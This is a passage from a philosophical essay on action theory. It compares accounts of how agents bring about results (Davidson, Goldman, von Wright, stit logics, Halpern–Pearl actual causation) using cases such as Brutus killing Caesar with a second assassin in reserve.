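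Rowland Stout's example of a sandcastle, which Zárdai discusses, supports a similar view. When the sea washes a sandcastle away, the castle's collapse is part of that process, not a later effect of it. Likewise, Stout says, a finger's motion is part of the process of the agent's moving it.

Alvarez and Hyman deny that actions are events, which Davidson and the part-whole view both assume. To raise one's arm, they say, is to cause it to rise. If raising it were an event, it would be either the rising itself or a cause of the rising. It can't be the rising, because causing something is not the same as the thing caused, just as making a pot is not the same as the pot. If it were a cause of the rising, it would presumably be an event in the nervous system, which nobody could see without special equipment. Yet we can see a soldier salute. They conclude that an action is an agent's causing of an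 event, and that this causing is not itself an event.

Alvarez and Hyman acknowledge in a note that their argument leaves open the possibility that raising an arm is a larger event that includes both an event in the nervous system and the rising of the arm. They observe that such an event would be partly invisible. This seems acceptable, since people say they have seen a ship even when its keel was under water.

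Davidson's case for events rests partly on logic. From "Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom" it follows that Donald buttered the toast. Davidson explains this by reading the first sentence as a statement that there is an event with several features:

∃*x* (Buttering(*x*) ∧ By(*x*, Donald) ∧ Object(*x*, toast) ∧ Location(*x*, bathroom))

Removing the last clause from the longer sentence gives the shorter one, so anyone who accepts the longer sentence must accept the shorter one. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows at most that talk about actions implies that there are events. The event may be what happened to the toast rather than Donald's action.

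On their view, two expressions refer to the same action if and only if the event the agent causes is the same in both cases. If Mary makes Fred blush, and Fred is the Secretary of State, then she also makes the Secretary of State blush, but there is only one blush and so only one action. If Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever, however, she performs two actions, because the lever's motion and the trap's opening are different events. Goldman would count two acts in Mary's case as well, and Davidson would count only one in Jessica's.

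### The time of a killing

These differences matter most when the effect takes time. Suppose a man shoots his rival on Monday and the rival dies on Thursday. If the killing is the shooting, it was over on Monday, when the victim was still alive. If the killing includes the death, it lasted until Thursday. On the second view, if the gunman himself died on Tuesday, he finished killing his rival two days after his own death.

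Davidson and Anscombe can reply that an event may happen before a particular description of it becomes true. Anscombe notes that it sounds odd to say a man married his widow, although he did marry the woman who later became his widow. Similarly, the shot on Monday was the killing, but nobody could truthfully call it a killing until the victim died on Thursday.

Those who think the shooting is the killing have a harder time explaining why "the shooting happened before the killing" sounds true. If they are the same action, we should be able to substitute one description for the other, but this gives the absurd statement that the shooting happened before the shooting. Anscombe suggested that the truth of such statements depends on how we describe the events, so the substitution isn't allowed. Another possible reply is that these statements only sound odd and are not false. The problem with Anscombe's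 reply is that "before" normally works whatever description we use. If the shot was the loudest noise in the street that day, and the shot came before the funeral, then the loudest noise came before the funeral too.

Goldman avoids the absurdity because he treats the shooting and the killing as distinct acts. But this leaves open when the killing happened. He also requires that when one act generates another, neither comes after the other, because a man who turns on a light by flipping a switch doesn't first flip the switch and then turn on the light. So Goldman can't simply say that the killing happened on Thursday.

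Supporters of the part-whole view can accept the long killing and say that an agent's contribution may end before the action does. Suppose a woman posts a warning to her sister on Monday and dies on Tuesday, and the letter arrives on Thursday. It doesn't sound absurd to say that she warned her sister, but it does sound strange to say on Wednesday that she is warning her.

Some philosophers take actions to be processes instead of completed events. This helps with Anscombe's question about when the man in her example poisons the household. While he pumps, it can be true that he *is poisoning* them, even if it never becomes true that he *has poisoned* them, because they go away for the week and never drink the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this view might also explain the order of events. Moving the hands and poisoning the household could be earlier and later stages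 of one process, much as an acorn and an oak are earlier and later stages of one organism.

Alvarez and Hyman accept that the killing has no precise date. If the queen poisoned the king in Elsinore on Tuesday and he died in Horsholm on Thursday, then she killed him last week, in Denmark. Anyone who wants more detail can ask when and where she poisoned him and when and where he died. A legal system may need a more exact answer, perhaps to decide which court should try her, but then it has to stipulate one. This seems right about what people know in such cases. Once we know when she poisoned him and when he died, it's hard to think of an investigation that would reveal a further date for the killing.

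The delay creates a problem for the notation of the movement-and-circumstances analysis. The pattern *a*, *l*, *c* ⟦ *M* ⟧ *a* does *A* at *l* has the same place and time on both sides, which is reasonable for a frog, whose tongue reaches the fly almost at once. With the gunman, we have to treat *l* as the time of the shot and record the time of the death separately. The circumstances must also include facts from after the shot, such as the surgeon's failure to stop the bleeding on Tuesday. "He has killed his rival" becomes true on Thursday because of the movement he executed on Monday and everything relevant that happened in between.

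### When a movement counts as something by convention

A vote by show of hands normally involves no such delay. Under the rules, a member who raises her hand when the chair calls for votes in favour has then voted. Even Alvarez and Hyman, who count two actions when Jessica opens the trap, count only one when Jean gives a signal by opening a window, if the window's opening is itself the signal. People say "by" in both cases, so the word alone doesn't determine how many actions there are.

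Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, gives a formal treatment of such conventions. He extends an existing computer language for describing the effects of actions, so that it can represent rules and institutions. The language describes a system of states and of labelled transitions from one state to another, where the labels stand for types of action. Sergot adds rules of this form:

*α* **counts as** *β* **if** *G*

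In a state where the circumstances *G* hold, a transition of type *α* is also a transition of type *β*, and it has the effects of both types.

In his main example, the birth of a child makes the parents happy. If at least one of them is a citizen of the Republic, the birth also counts as the child's acquisition of citizenship and so makes the child a citizen. The event makes the parents happy because it is a birth, and it makes the child a citizen because it is an acquisition of citizenship. If neither parent is a citizen, the birth has only the first kind of effect.

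Keeping the types apart matters when something is forbidden. Suppose the Republic forbids couples to have a second child. That doesn't mean it forbids the child to become a citizen, because people can acquire citizenship through naturalisation. But suppose it forbids any child of Adam and Eve to be a citizen. Then if Adam or Eve is a citizen, the rules also forbid the birth, since it would make the child a citizen.

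Sergot uses the same form of rule to separate attempts from successes. Jeremy, who is ten, offers to sell his father's car to Alex. In one sense he has made an offer, since he has said the sort of thing people say when they offer to sell a car, but in another sense he hasn't, because he has no legal power to offer it. For Sergot, having the power to do something like this means that one's attempt to do it counts as doing it. At the auction, one rule can make a raised hand count as an attempt to bid, and a second can make the attempt count as a bid if the person has registered as a buyer.

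Sergot also calls this relation "conventional generation", Goldman's name for his second kind of generation. But in Sergot's system, when one thing counts as another, a single transition belongs to two types. This is consistent with Anscombe and Davidson's view of how many things happen. It also keeps Goldman's distinction between the properties involved, which the rules about citizenship depend on.

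### Basic actions and the means to others

If people do some things by doing others, it seems that there must be something they do without doing anything else first. Otherwise, the visitor would have to do something else before pressing the button, and something else before that, and so on, and she could never begin. Most philosophers have therefore accepted that there are such "basic actions", but "by doing something else" has several meanings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a baseball pitcher pitches by moving his hands, so in one sense pitching isn't basic. But he may be unable to move his hands in just that way unless he is actually throwing a ball, so in terms of know-how, pitching may be the most basic thing he can do.

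Michael Thompson has questioned whether there are any basic actions, in the sense of actions we do without doing something else as a means. A man who intentionally pushes a stone from one point to another also intentionally pushes it half that distance, and half of that again. It seems that he did each part of the action, however small, by doing some smaller part.

The brain events that cause a person's arm to rise when she raises it present a different difficulty, since one might think that she raises her arm by causing them. Alvarez and Hyman imagine someone who raises his arm during an experiment because he wants such events to occur. They argue that he ensures that the events *have* occurred, by doing something that only happens after them, but that he doesn't cause them. If so, raising an arm can still be basic, and the earlier events are part of the workings of parts of his body.

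Davidson, Goldman and most of their successors assume that a means always *constitutes* the action it serves, wholly or in part, as raising one's arm constitutes voting. Kelley (2022), in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action*, argues that some means are instead *productive*: they cause the action and are not part of it.

Kelley's main example is Ananya, who has lost the normal use of her leg after a stroke. Ananya controls the leg with a remote, setting the speed, direction and path of a kick before pressing the buttons. Kelley holds that Ananya intentionally kicks, and that pressing the buttons is a productive means to the kick.

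The example depends on the meaning of "kick". Kelley compares Ananya with Atika, who makes her paralysed arm go up by pressing a button. "Raising one's arm" plausibly means causing it to rise, so pressing the button constitutes Atika's raising her arm. But "kicking" does not mean causing one's leg to swing, since tapping one's own knee with a reflex hammer causes a kick but is not itself a kick. So if Ananya's kick is an action at all, it is the swing of her leg and not the pressing of the buttons.

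Kelley sets out conditions that are together sufficient for the effect of an earlier action to be an action too. She does not claim that everything people bring about in their own bodies is an action. The effect must be a movement of the agent's own body or mind, of a kind that could be the action in question, such as a kick. The agent must keep intending to perform that action until the movement is complete. The agent must also intentionally use the earlier action as a method of performing it, and the earlier action must cause the movement in the normal way, not by a fluke.

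Kieran Setiya says that a man who drops his trousers in public can make himself blush but doesn't blush intentionally. An opponent might similarly say that Ananya intentionally makes herself kick but doesn't intentionally kick, because she can't adjust the kick once she has pressed the buttons. Kelley replies that people can't stop some ordinary actions halfway either, such as flicking away a crumb. She adds that if intentional action always required control while it was going on, Ananya might not even intentionally make herself kick, because she may have no way to ensure, while she presses the buttons, that the signal reaches her leg.

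That reply works against an objection based on control, but Setiya's example still has some force. Most people can only undergo a blush, and it isn't obvious that planning one makes it something they do. Ananya's kick is more convincing because kicking is already something people do on purpose.

### What an account of accomplishment has to settle

Israel and colleagues don't have to decide between Davidson and Goldman. They can say that Brutus made one movement and has two properties, stabbing Caesar and killing him. Davidson can add that there was one event with two descriptions, and Goldman can add that there were two acts. Alvarez and Hyman can add that there were two causings, since the wound and the death are different events. They can all accept the same entries in the notation, and their additions don't change what would have happened if Caesar had worn a breastplate.

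The analysis also does not need an absolutely basic action. It can trace results from any movement, or from the nerve signals Israel mentioned as an alternative.

In practice, someone who asks how many things a person did usually wants to count something more specific, such as throws or deaths. If a soldier throws a grenade that kills three guards, he has made one throw, and three people have died. A court can charge him with three killings by counting the deaths, without deciding how many events his action comprised.

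The difference between producing and amounting to matters because it determines which facts can prevent the accomplishment. If a bell fails to ring, an electrician should look for a break between the button and the hammer. If a raised hand fails to count as a vote, there may be nothing physically wrong, and the clerk should check the rules and the list of members. The difference also determines whether there is time to intervene. A surgeon can still save the gunman's victim on Tuesday, but no one can intervene between a hand's being raised and the vote it constitutes, though the chair might later annul the vote.

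An account of accomplishment must also specify which movement it starts from. Suppose Ananya presses a remote with her thumb, which makes her leg swing and send a ball into a net. If the account starts from the movement of her thumb, the swing of her leg is a result and the motion of the ball is a further result. If it starts from the swing of her leg, pressing the remote is part of what led to that movement. Either way, she has put the ball in the net. But if the rules of a game award a goal only to a player who kicks the ball, the referee has to decide whether the swing of her leg was itself something she did.

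## What the movement contributed and what would have happened anyway

A movement produces a result outside the body only with help from the circumstances. Ananya's thumb would have moved nothing if the battery in her remote had been flat. Sometimes the circumstances produce the result without the movement, as when a short circuit was already ringing the bell before the visitor pressed the button. So a movement doesn't bring about a result just because the movement and its circumstances together suffice for it. Requiring that the result would not have occurred without the movement seems too strict, since a man can kill a victim whom someone else was about to kill.

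### Causes and background conditions

Flipping a switch turns on a light only if the bulb works, a wire joins it to the switch and the city has power. The computer scientist Jerry Hobbs calls the whole set of states and events behind an effect its *causal complex*. *Causality*, a chapter that sets out his theory in formal logic, gives a causal complex two properties. If everything in it holds or happens, so does the effect. Every member is also relevant, meaning that without it the rest would no longer be a causal complex for that effect, which rules out things like the colour of the switch.

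The light needs the bulb as much as it needs the flip of the switch, so the complex alone doesn't explain why people name the flip as the cause. Hobbs answers that most members of a complex are *presumable*. Bulbs usually work and cities usually have power, but at any given moment it is unusual for someone to be flipping that switch. The cause is the part of the complex that we cannot presume, and the other parts are enabling conditions.

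This explains why people would call the cut wire the cause of the doorbell's silence on Tuesday but would not call the intact wire the cause of its ringing on Monday. *Causality* includes an axiom that if one thing enables another, the absence of the first causes the absence of the second. An intact wire is normal, so a cut one is abnormal, and we cannot presume it.

The conditions we presume also depend on what we are asking. *Causality* acknowledges that gravity can be the cause of a desk's staying on the floor, even though gravity is entirely normal. Someone who says this is, for the moment, not taking gravity for granted. Similarly, a fire investigator takes oxygen for granted in a kitchen but not in a laboratory chamber that is supposed to contain none. This flexibility does little harm to a theory of accomplishment, because the visitor's press belongs to the complex whether we call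 it *the* cause or one condition among many.

Presumed conditions can also break a chain of causes. *Causality* gives an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham: making a car lighter makes it go faster, and taking out the engine makes it lighter, but taking out the engine doesn't make it go faster. Making the car lighter speeds it up only if it still has an engine. So a chain of "by" holds only if the conditions needed for each step are all met on the same occasion.

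Hobbs says that in practice we can never specify everything in a causal complex. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had met the same difficulty when trying to write down common-sense knowledge for computers, and called it the *qualification problem*. For example, crossing a river in a rowing boat requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. The boat must also not leak or be chained to the bank, and a reader can always think of another requirement.

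Listing more conditions would not solve the problem, because most of them require that nothing of a certain kind interferes, and there is no complete list of the kinds of thing that can interfere. Adding "and nothing else prevents the crossing" would make the rule trivial, since it would then state only that rowing gets you across unless something prevents it. McCarthy instead proposed *circumscription*, a form of reasoning in which a program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from what it already knows. The program concludes that the boat will cross, and withdraws the conclusion if someone mentions a leak. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because a new premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction.

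The qualification problem is more serious for predictions than for accomplishments. Before the visitor presses the button, she cannot check everything that might stop the bell. Once her press has rung it, all the conditions must have been in place, including those nobody would have thought to list. The definition of "by" requires the circumstances to have been of the right kind, which they can be even if no one can describe that kind completely. But someone who cannot list the conditions cannot fully state the constraint either, so any explanation we actually give of an accomplishment relies on a good deal of unstated knowledge.

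### Four ways of interfering with a door

To identify what an agent contributes, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright compared what happens when the agent acts with what would have happened if no one had. In *Norm and Action* (1963), he describes acting as interfering with the course of nature. *Act and Ability*, a chapter of that book, considers whether a door is open on two successive occasions and distinguishes four kinds of elementary act. In von Wright's notation, lightly adapted, *p* means the door is open, *T* marks the transition from the first occasion to the second, and *d* means an agent does it.

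| Kind of act | Door before | Door after, without the agent | Door after, with the agent | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing | Closed | Closed | Open | *d*(¬*pTp*) |
| Destroying | Open | Open | Closed | *d*(*pT*¬*p*) |
| Preserving | Open | Closed | Open | *d*(*pTp*) |
| Suppressing | Closed | Open | Closed | *d*(¬*pT*¬*p*) |

A description of the door before and after the act leaves out what would have happened without the act. Suppose a man leans against a closed door. If a spring would otherwise pull it open, he is suppressing its opening. If the door would stay closed anyway, he is making no difference to whether it is open. Von Wright says that if a spring pulls a door open as soon as it closes, there is no such act as opening that door, although people can still close it or hold it closed.

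The next chapter of the book, *The Logic of Action*, argues that the four acts exclude one another. On any one occasion the door is either open or closed, and left to itself it would either change or stay as it is. Nobody can preserve and destroy the same state at once, because a state can be preserved only if it would otherwise have vanished and destroyed only if it would otherwise have lasted.

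Von Wright adds four *forbearances*, one for each act. To forbear is to leave undone something that one can do, so failing to stop the rain is not a forbearance. This helps a little with the gardener who let the roses die. He forbore to water them, since he could have done it before he fell asleep and it would have preserved them. Someone on another continent did not forbear, because they could not have watered the roses. But a postman who passed the watering can every morning also forbore, so we still need the gardener's promise to distinguish him from the postman.

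van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022), in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, object that the four kinds give the agent too much control. In each row of the table, the agent alone decides what becomes of the door, which ends up one way if she acts and the other way if she doesn't. Usually other people and the weather also have some influence. They therefore let an action have several possible outcomes. In their example, someone cuts the tape on a parcel with a knife. The parcel ends up open in every future that may follow, but it is not undamaged in all of them. If she doesn't cut the tape, there is at least one future in which the parcel stays closed. She can therefore produce an open parcel by cutting the tape, even though it might have come open without her.

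### Seeing to it that

A group of logics called *stit*, short for "sees to it that", makes this idea exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), these logics represent time as a branching tree. Each *moment* has one past and, usually, many possible futures. A *history* is one complete path through the tree. An agent can rarely select a single history, but she can rule some out by acting. The theory therefore divides the histories that pass through each moment into *choice cells*, one for each action available to her then. Histories in the same cell share her choice but may differ in what other agents or nature do later.

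Whether a statement about the future is true depends on both the moment and the history. At noon, "the bell will ring" may be true on one history and false on another.

The version that matters most here is the *deliberative stit*, to which Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, devoted a long study. For an agent *a* and a statement *φ*, the sentence [*a* dstit: *φ*] is true at moment *m* on history *h* if and only if:

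1. *φ* is true at *m* on every history in the choice cell that contains *h*, and
2. *φ* is false at *m* on at least one history that passes through *m*.

The first clause is the positive condition and the second is the negative condition. If *H* is the set of all histories through *m*, *C*(*h*) is the choice cell containing *h*, and ⟦*φ*⟧ is the set of histories in *H* on which *φ* is true at *m*, the two clauses together are:

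*C*(*h*) ⊆ ⟦*φ*⟧ and ⟦*φ*⟧ ≠ *H*

Suppose that the visitor is at the door at noon, and that she can press the button or leave it alone. The wiring is sound, but it is still open whether the neighbour will wake. That gives four histories:

| History | Visitor | Bell | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | Presses | Rings | Wakes |
| *h*₂ | Presses | Rings | Sleeps on |
| *h*₃ | Does not press | Silent | Wakes, because of a lorry |
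| *h*₄ | Does not press | Silent | Sleeps on |

Her two choice cells are {*h*₁, *h*₂} and {*h*₃, *h*₄}. Suppose *h*₁ is the actual history. The bell rings on both *h*₁ and *h*₂, so the positive condition holds. It is silent on *h*₃, so the negative condition holds too. She therefore sees to it that the bell rings.

She does not see to it that the neighbour wakes, even if the bell wakes him on *h*₁, because he sleeps on in *h*₂, which is in the same cell as *h*₁. The analysis by Israel and colleagues gives the opposite result, because the circumstances on *h*₁ include how lightly the neighbour happened to be sleeping when the bell rang, and in those circumstances her push woke him. Under stit, an agent sees to only what her choice guarantees, given what is already settled when she makes it. If it had been settled at noon that he would be sleeping lightly enough, *h*₂ would not have been a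 possible history, and she would have seen to it that he woke. Stit therefore handles accidental accomplishments poorly but is better at identifying what was in the agent's power.

Now suppose that by noon a short circuit has set the bell ringing, and that it will keep ringing whatever she does. The bell rings on all four histories. The positive condition still holds, but the negative condition fails, so she does not see to it that the bell rings. *Seeing to it that*, a set of lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum, makes the same point about rain. A student can study or slack, but it will rain either way, so the student does not see to it that it rains by doing either.

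A simpler operator, the *Chellas stit*, drops the negative condition, so by that definition the student does see to it that it rains. An agent deliberatively sees to something if and only if she sees to it in Chellas's sense and it was not already settled, so the two operators disagree only about what is settled.

The negative condition requires only that the result *might* have failed to occur, not that it *would* have failed to occur if the visitor had chosen differently. If a passing child presses the button on *h*₃, the bell is silent only on *h*₄. The visitor still sees to it that the bell rings on *h*₁, because there is a history, *h*₄, on which it doesn't.

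So far the definition covers what the visitor is seeing to at noon, not what she has accomplished a minute later. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) describes an older operator, the *achievement stit*, which concerns the results of past choices. At one minute past twelve, she has seen to it that the bell has rung if an earlier choice of hers guaranteed that it would have rung by then, and if it could have failed to ring by then.

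The deliberative stit also gives an exact account of refraining. On one definition, a student refrains from passing an exam if she doesn't see to it that she passes but could have. On another, she refrains if she sees to it that she doesn't see to it that she passes. According to *Seeing to it that*, the equivalence of these definitions is a theorem of stit logic. On either definition, refraining requires the ability to act, as von Wright's forbearing does.

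### What follows from bringing something about

Other logicians began with general principles instead of a tree of histories. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger and his student Ingmar Pörn developed logics of "bringing it about that", and Dag Elgesem continued the work in *The modal logic of agency* (1997). If *Eφ* means that a certain agent brings it about that *φ*, the main principles of Elgesem's version are these:

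- *Eφ* → *φ*. What an agent brings about is true. If Brutus has brought it about that Caesar is dead, then Caesar is dead.
- (*Eφ* ∧ *Eψ*) → *E*(*φ* ∧ *ψ*). An agent who brings about two things brings about both together.
- If *φ* and *ψ* are logically equivalent, so are *Eφ* and *Eψ*. It makes no difference how we word what the agent brings about.
- ¬*E*⊤, where ⊤ is any tautology. Nobody brings it about that the door is either open or not open.
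- From *Eφ*, and the fact that *φ* entails *ψ*, it does not follow that *Eψ*.

The third and fourth principles provide a short argument for the last. Suppose the visitor brings it about that the bell rings. "The bell rings" is logically equivalent to "the bell rings, and the door is either open or not open", so she brings that about too. This conjunction entails that the door is either open or not open. If agents brought about everything that follows from what they bring about, she and anyone else who ever brought about anything would have brought about a tautology, which the fourth principle rules out.

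Herzig and colleagues report that the first three principles hold in all the versions of stit and of bringing about that they survey. The fourth is disputed. The Chellas stit implies that every agent sees to every tautology, because a tautology is true whatever the agent chooses. This does not hold in Elgesem's logic or the deliberative stit. The disagreement also affects logics of obligation. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) notes that tautologies are obligatory in a basic stit logic of obligation, and adds deliberative operators for obligations that an agent can violate.

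The fourth principle excludes less than the negative condition of the deliberative stit does. "It is raining" is not a tautology, so none of the principles rules out the student bringing about rain that was already on its way. The principles constrain which statements about bringing things about can be true together, but something else has to determine which are true. In Elgesem's formal semantics, a function picks out the possible worlds in which an agent realises her ability to bring about a given result, and she brings it about if the actual world is one of them. The theory restricts this function only enough to make the principles true.

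Philosophers also disagree about whether a person who brings about two things together brings about each of them. The lecture notes give a small model in which, under the deliberative stit, the person does not. Suppose there are two histories, and it rains on both. The visitor presses the doorbell on the first but not on the second. On the first history, she sees to it that the bell rings and it is raining, but she does not see to it that it is raining. Von Wright held the opposite view, that someone who makes two states vanish has made each of them vanish. If one of the changes took place without him, he thought, it would not be quite accurate to say that he effected both. This is closer to ordinary usage, since few people would say that the visitor brought it about that the bell rang and it was raining. It also avoids the argument about tautologies, because von Wright's rule covers only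 combinations of particular changes, and a tautology is not a change.

Another dispute concerns people who act through others. According to an old legal maxim, whoever does something through another person does it himself, so a consul who makes a guard open the gate has opened the gate. Some logicians accept this, but Elgesem does not. Herzig and colleagues mention a compromise that has separate operators for direct and indirect agency and applies the maxim only to indirect agency. Hyman's remark that Stalin killed millions suggests that ordinary verbs often report indirect agency.

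Stit logics do not help much with this question, because they assume that agents choose independently, so that any combination of their choices is possible. It follows that, in Chellas's sense, one agent can see to it that another sees to something only if that thing was already settled. Herzig and colleagues doubt that independence holds for actions, as opposed to attempts. Either of two people can walk through a narrow doorway, and both can try at once, but they cannot both succeed.

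### A second assassin

Suppose another conspirator, Cassius, is standing behind Caesar with his own knife. If Brutus fails for any reason, Cassius will strike at once and will not miss. Brutus thrusts his arm as before and Caesar dies, so Cassius never moves.

The simplest test of dependence is the *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause of an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred without the act. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases and traces it to David Hume. Suppose Brutus stabs Caesar to death, but Cassius would have killed Caesar a moment later if Brutus had not. The test implies that Brutus did not cause Caesar's death, since Caesar would have died anyway. Cassius did not cause it either, because he did nothing. This can't be right, because the knife followed Brutus's hand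 and pierced Caesar's heart exactly as it would have if Cassius had stayed at home.

Applying the test to the particular death that occurred could give the right result for Brutus, but it would also count as killers many people who only affect when or how someone dies. Without Brutus, Caesar would have died slightly later and from a different wound, so arguably his actual death would not have happened. But suppose a surgeon operates on the gunman's victim on Tuesday, so that he dies on Thursday instead of Wednesday. Without the surgeon, the death on Thursday would not have happened, but she did not kill him.

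Philosophers say that Brutus *pre-empted* Cassius. In other cases of pre-emption, both people act. Halpern uses a well-known story in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. *Causality* takes an example from the film *Gosford Park*. A woman knows that her son is about to kill his father, so she poisons the father first. The son finds him slumped in his chair, thinks he is asleep, and stabs him.

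*Causality* includes the poisoning in the causal complex for the death but excludes the stabbing, for two reasons. The first is that the man would have died without the stabbing, but this would also exclude the poisoning, since he would have died without that too. The second, better reason is that the son stabbed a corpse. A stab can be part of a causal complex for a death only if the complex also includes the fact that the victim is alive, and here he was not. By the same standard, Brutus's thrust is part of a causal complex for Caesar's death, because Caesar was alive, his chest was within reach, and everything else that a fatal stabbing requires was in place. The conditions for Cassius to kill Caesar were incomplete, since Cassius would strike only if Brutus failed.

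Von Wright also gets this case right, but his reason is less convincing. He holds that a person can produce a change only if it would not have happened "of itself", meaning without any agent. Cassius is an agent, so the death he would have caused doesn't count as happening of itself. Von Wright's own examples fit this rule. If one man shoots another at the very moment when the other dies of a stroke, he has not killed him. But if two men shoot a third at the same time, and either shot would have been fatal, each of them has killed him individually.

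In another version of the case, a machine takes Cassius's place. A spring-loaded blade in Caesar's chair will go off unless Brutus's blow lands first. On von Wright's account, Caesar's death would now have happened of itself, so Brutus has not killed him. Yet Brutus has stabbed a living man through the heart in both versions, and it is hard to see why he should count as a killer when the backup is another person but not when it is a machine.

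The deliberative stit gives a similar pair of verdicts. Suppose that Caesar's death is inevitable once Brutus has struck. If Brutus holds still, Cassius chooses a moment later whether to strike, and on some history he loses his nerve and Caesar lives. This satisfies the negative condition, so Brutus sees to it that Caesar dies. If a reliable machine takes Cassius's place, Caesar dies on every history, so Brutus does not see to it that Caesar dies. The same is true if Cassius is so resolute that he could not hold back. In stit theory, the verdict depends on whether Cassius *might* have failed to strike, but we know from the story only that he *would* have struck.

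### Holding the second assassin still

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed their definition of *actual cause* for cases of this kind. They published versions of it in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. Researchers have since used it to define what an artificial agent intends.

We first represent the situation by variables, and by equations that say how each variable depends on the others. Let *B* be 1 if Brutus stabs Caesar and 0 if he doesn't, let *R* be 1 if Cassius is ready to act, let *C* be 1 if Cassius stabs Caesar, and let *D* be 1 if Caesar dies. The equations are:

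*C* = 1 if *R* = 1 and *B* = 0; otherwise *C* = 0

*D* = 1 if *B* = 1 or *C* = 1; otherwise *D* = 0

In the story, *B*, *R* and *D* are 1 and *C* is 0. In Halpern's simplified version, a fact or combination of facts is an actual cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the result both actually obtain.
2. We can choose some of the other variables, or none, such that if we hold them at their *actual* values and change the fact, the result no longer follows.
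3. The combination contains nothing superfluous. No smaller part of it would meet the second condition.

If we choose no variables in the second step, the test is the but-for test. We set *B* to 0, the first equation makes *C* equal to 1, and Caesar still dies. But we may also hold *C* at 0, its actual value, because Cassius did not strike. If we then set *B* to 0, *D* becomes 0 and Caesar lives, so Brutus's stab is an actual cause of the death. Cassius's readiness is not an actual cause, because if we set *R* to 0, Brutus still stabs Caesar, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't prevent the death.

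Holding Cassius still removes an alternative route to Caesar's death, so that we can see whether the route through Brutus's knife was working. In effect, it returns us to the original story, in which Brutus was the only assassin. One might object that this means imagining something impossible, a Cassius who is determined to strike if Brutus fails and who does nothing when Brutus fails. But we can use the definition without claiming that this could happen.

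A more serious difficulty is that the verdict depends on the variables we choose. Suppose we leave out *C* and say only that Caesar dies if Brutus stabs him or Cassius is ready. This correctly summarizes who lives and who dies, but it has no variable for whether Cassius actually strikes, so we cannot hold that variable at 0. Brutus's stab is then a cause only jointly with Cassius's readiness. To get the right answer, we have to know that the difference between being ready to stab and stabbing matters. The *Gosford Park* case similarly needs a variable for whether the son's knife wounded a living man.

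*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) offers a different repair of the but-for test. It replaces all the pre-empted acts with acts that have no effect, then tests whether the result depends on the supposed cause. If we replace the son's stabbing in this way, the father would have lived without the poison. This gives the right answer, but we must first identify which acts the poisoning pre-empted, so the method is better suited to checking a theory of causes than to replacing one. The paper also notes that a pre-empted cause can come before the cause that pre-empts it, as when a man takes a slow poison at breakfast and dies of a stab wound at noon.

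The case is less clear if Brutus and Cassius stab Caesar at the same instant and either wound would have killed him. This is *overdetermination*, as in Halpern's forest fire, where lightning strikes just as an arsonist drops a match. The original Halpern–Pearl definition counts each stab as a cause because it allows us, under further conditions, to set other variables to values they did not actually have. The simplified definition counts only the two stabs together as a cause, and each stab as part of it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) argues that the Halpern–Pearl theory separates pre-emption from overdetermination inconsistently. In an example about Jane and Julie, the theory improves on the but-for test in one model but agrees with it in another, where the paper argues it should not.

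By every test, Brutus brought about Caesar's death in the original story. The table shows the results for four harder cases. In the last column, Caesar has a fatal stroke just before the knife reaches him, and he would have had it whatever Brutus did.

| Test | Cassius in reserve | Machine in reserve | Both stab at once | Fatal stroke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movement and its circumstances suffice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
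| The movement is part of a complete causal complex | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| But-for test | No | No | No | No |
| Von Wright's comparison | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deliberative stit | Yes, if Cassius might have held back | No | Yes | No |
| Halpern–Pearl, simplified | Yes | Yes | Only jointly with Cassius | No |

The principles of Kanger, Pörn and Elgesem have no row because they are compatible with either answer in every column.

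Bare sufficiency fails in the case of the stroke, and the but-for test fails whenever someone or something else would have killed Caesar. The causal complex and the Halpern–Pearl definition do better because both are based on how the death actually came about. On either view, what Brutus accomplished depends on whether his thrust was part of what actually killed Caesar, even if Caesar would have died without it. The causal complex is closer to the analysis by Israel and colleagues, since it too relies on laws and the conditions they require. The Halpern–Pearl definition gives a procedure for checking the answer, as long as the model includes the right variables.

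Whether Brutus made any difference to Caesar's fate is a separate question. He made very little, because Cassius was standing there ready to act in his place. Someone planning the conspiracy would want to know this before recruiting Brutus, but it would be no defence at Brutus's trial.

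## What it is to succeed relative to a chosen end

Brutus killed Caesar even with Cassius waiting behind him. Whether his thrust succeeded depends on the end we measure it against, though its results are the same whichever end we use. If Brutus's end was Caesar's death, the thrust succeeded. If his end was to save Rome from one-man rule, it failed, since Augustus came to power.

### A relation between an execution and an end

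An execution *succeeds* relative to an end if the end is among its results, in the actual circumstances and under the constraints that hold there. Otherwise it fails relative to that end. If Res(*e*, *c*, *K*) is the set of results that execution *e* has in circumstances *c* under constraints *K*, then:

*e* succeeds relative to *E* if and only if *E* ∈ Res(*e*, *c*, *K*)

A result is something the execution helped to produce. If a short circuit is already ringing the bell when a visitor pushes the button, her push doesn't succeed, even though she wanted the bell to ring and it is ringing.

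Under this definition, success does not depend on what the agent believes. The visitor had every reason to expect the bell to ring, but her push failed because someone had cut the wire.

It also treats success as all or nothing. A man who goes out for six eggs and comes home with five has failed relative to getting six. Anyone who wants to give him partial credit can replace the single end with several, perhaps one for each egg.

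A full statement of an end includes a time. At one minute past noon the visitor is still on the step, but the neighbour may yet come down and open the door. The visitor's push has failed relative to being inside by one minute past, but nobody can say yet whether it will succeed relative to being inside by ten past. In the planning research that Moore and Israel summarise, plans similarly have to be finite because people want to reach their goals at some definite point.

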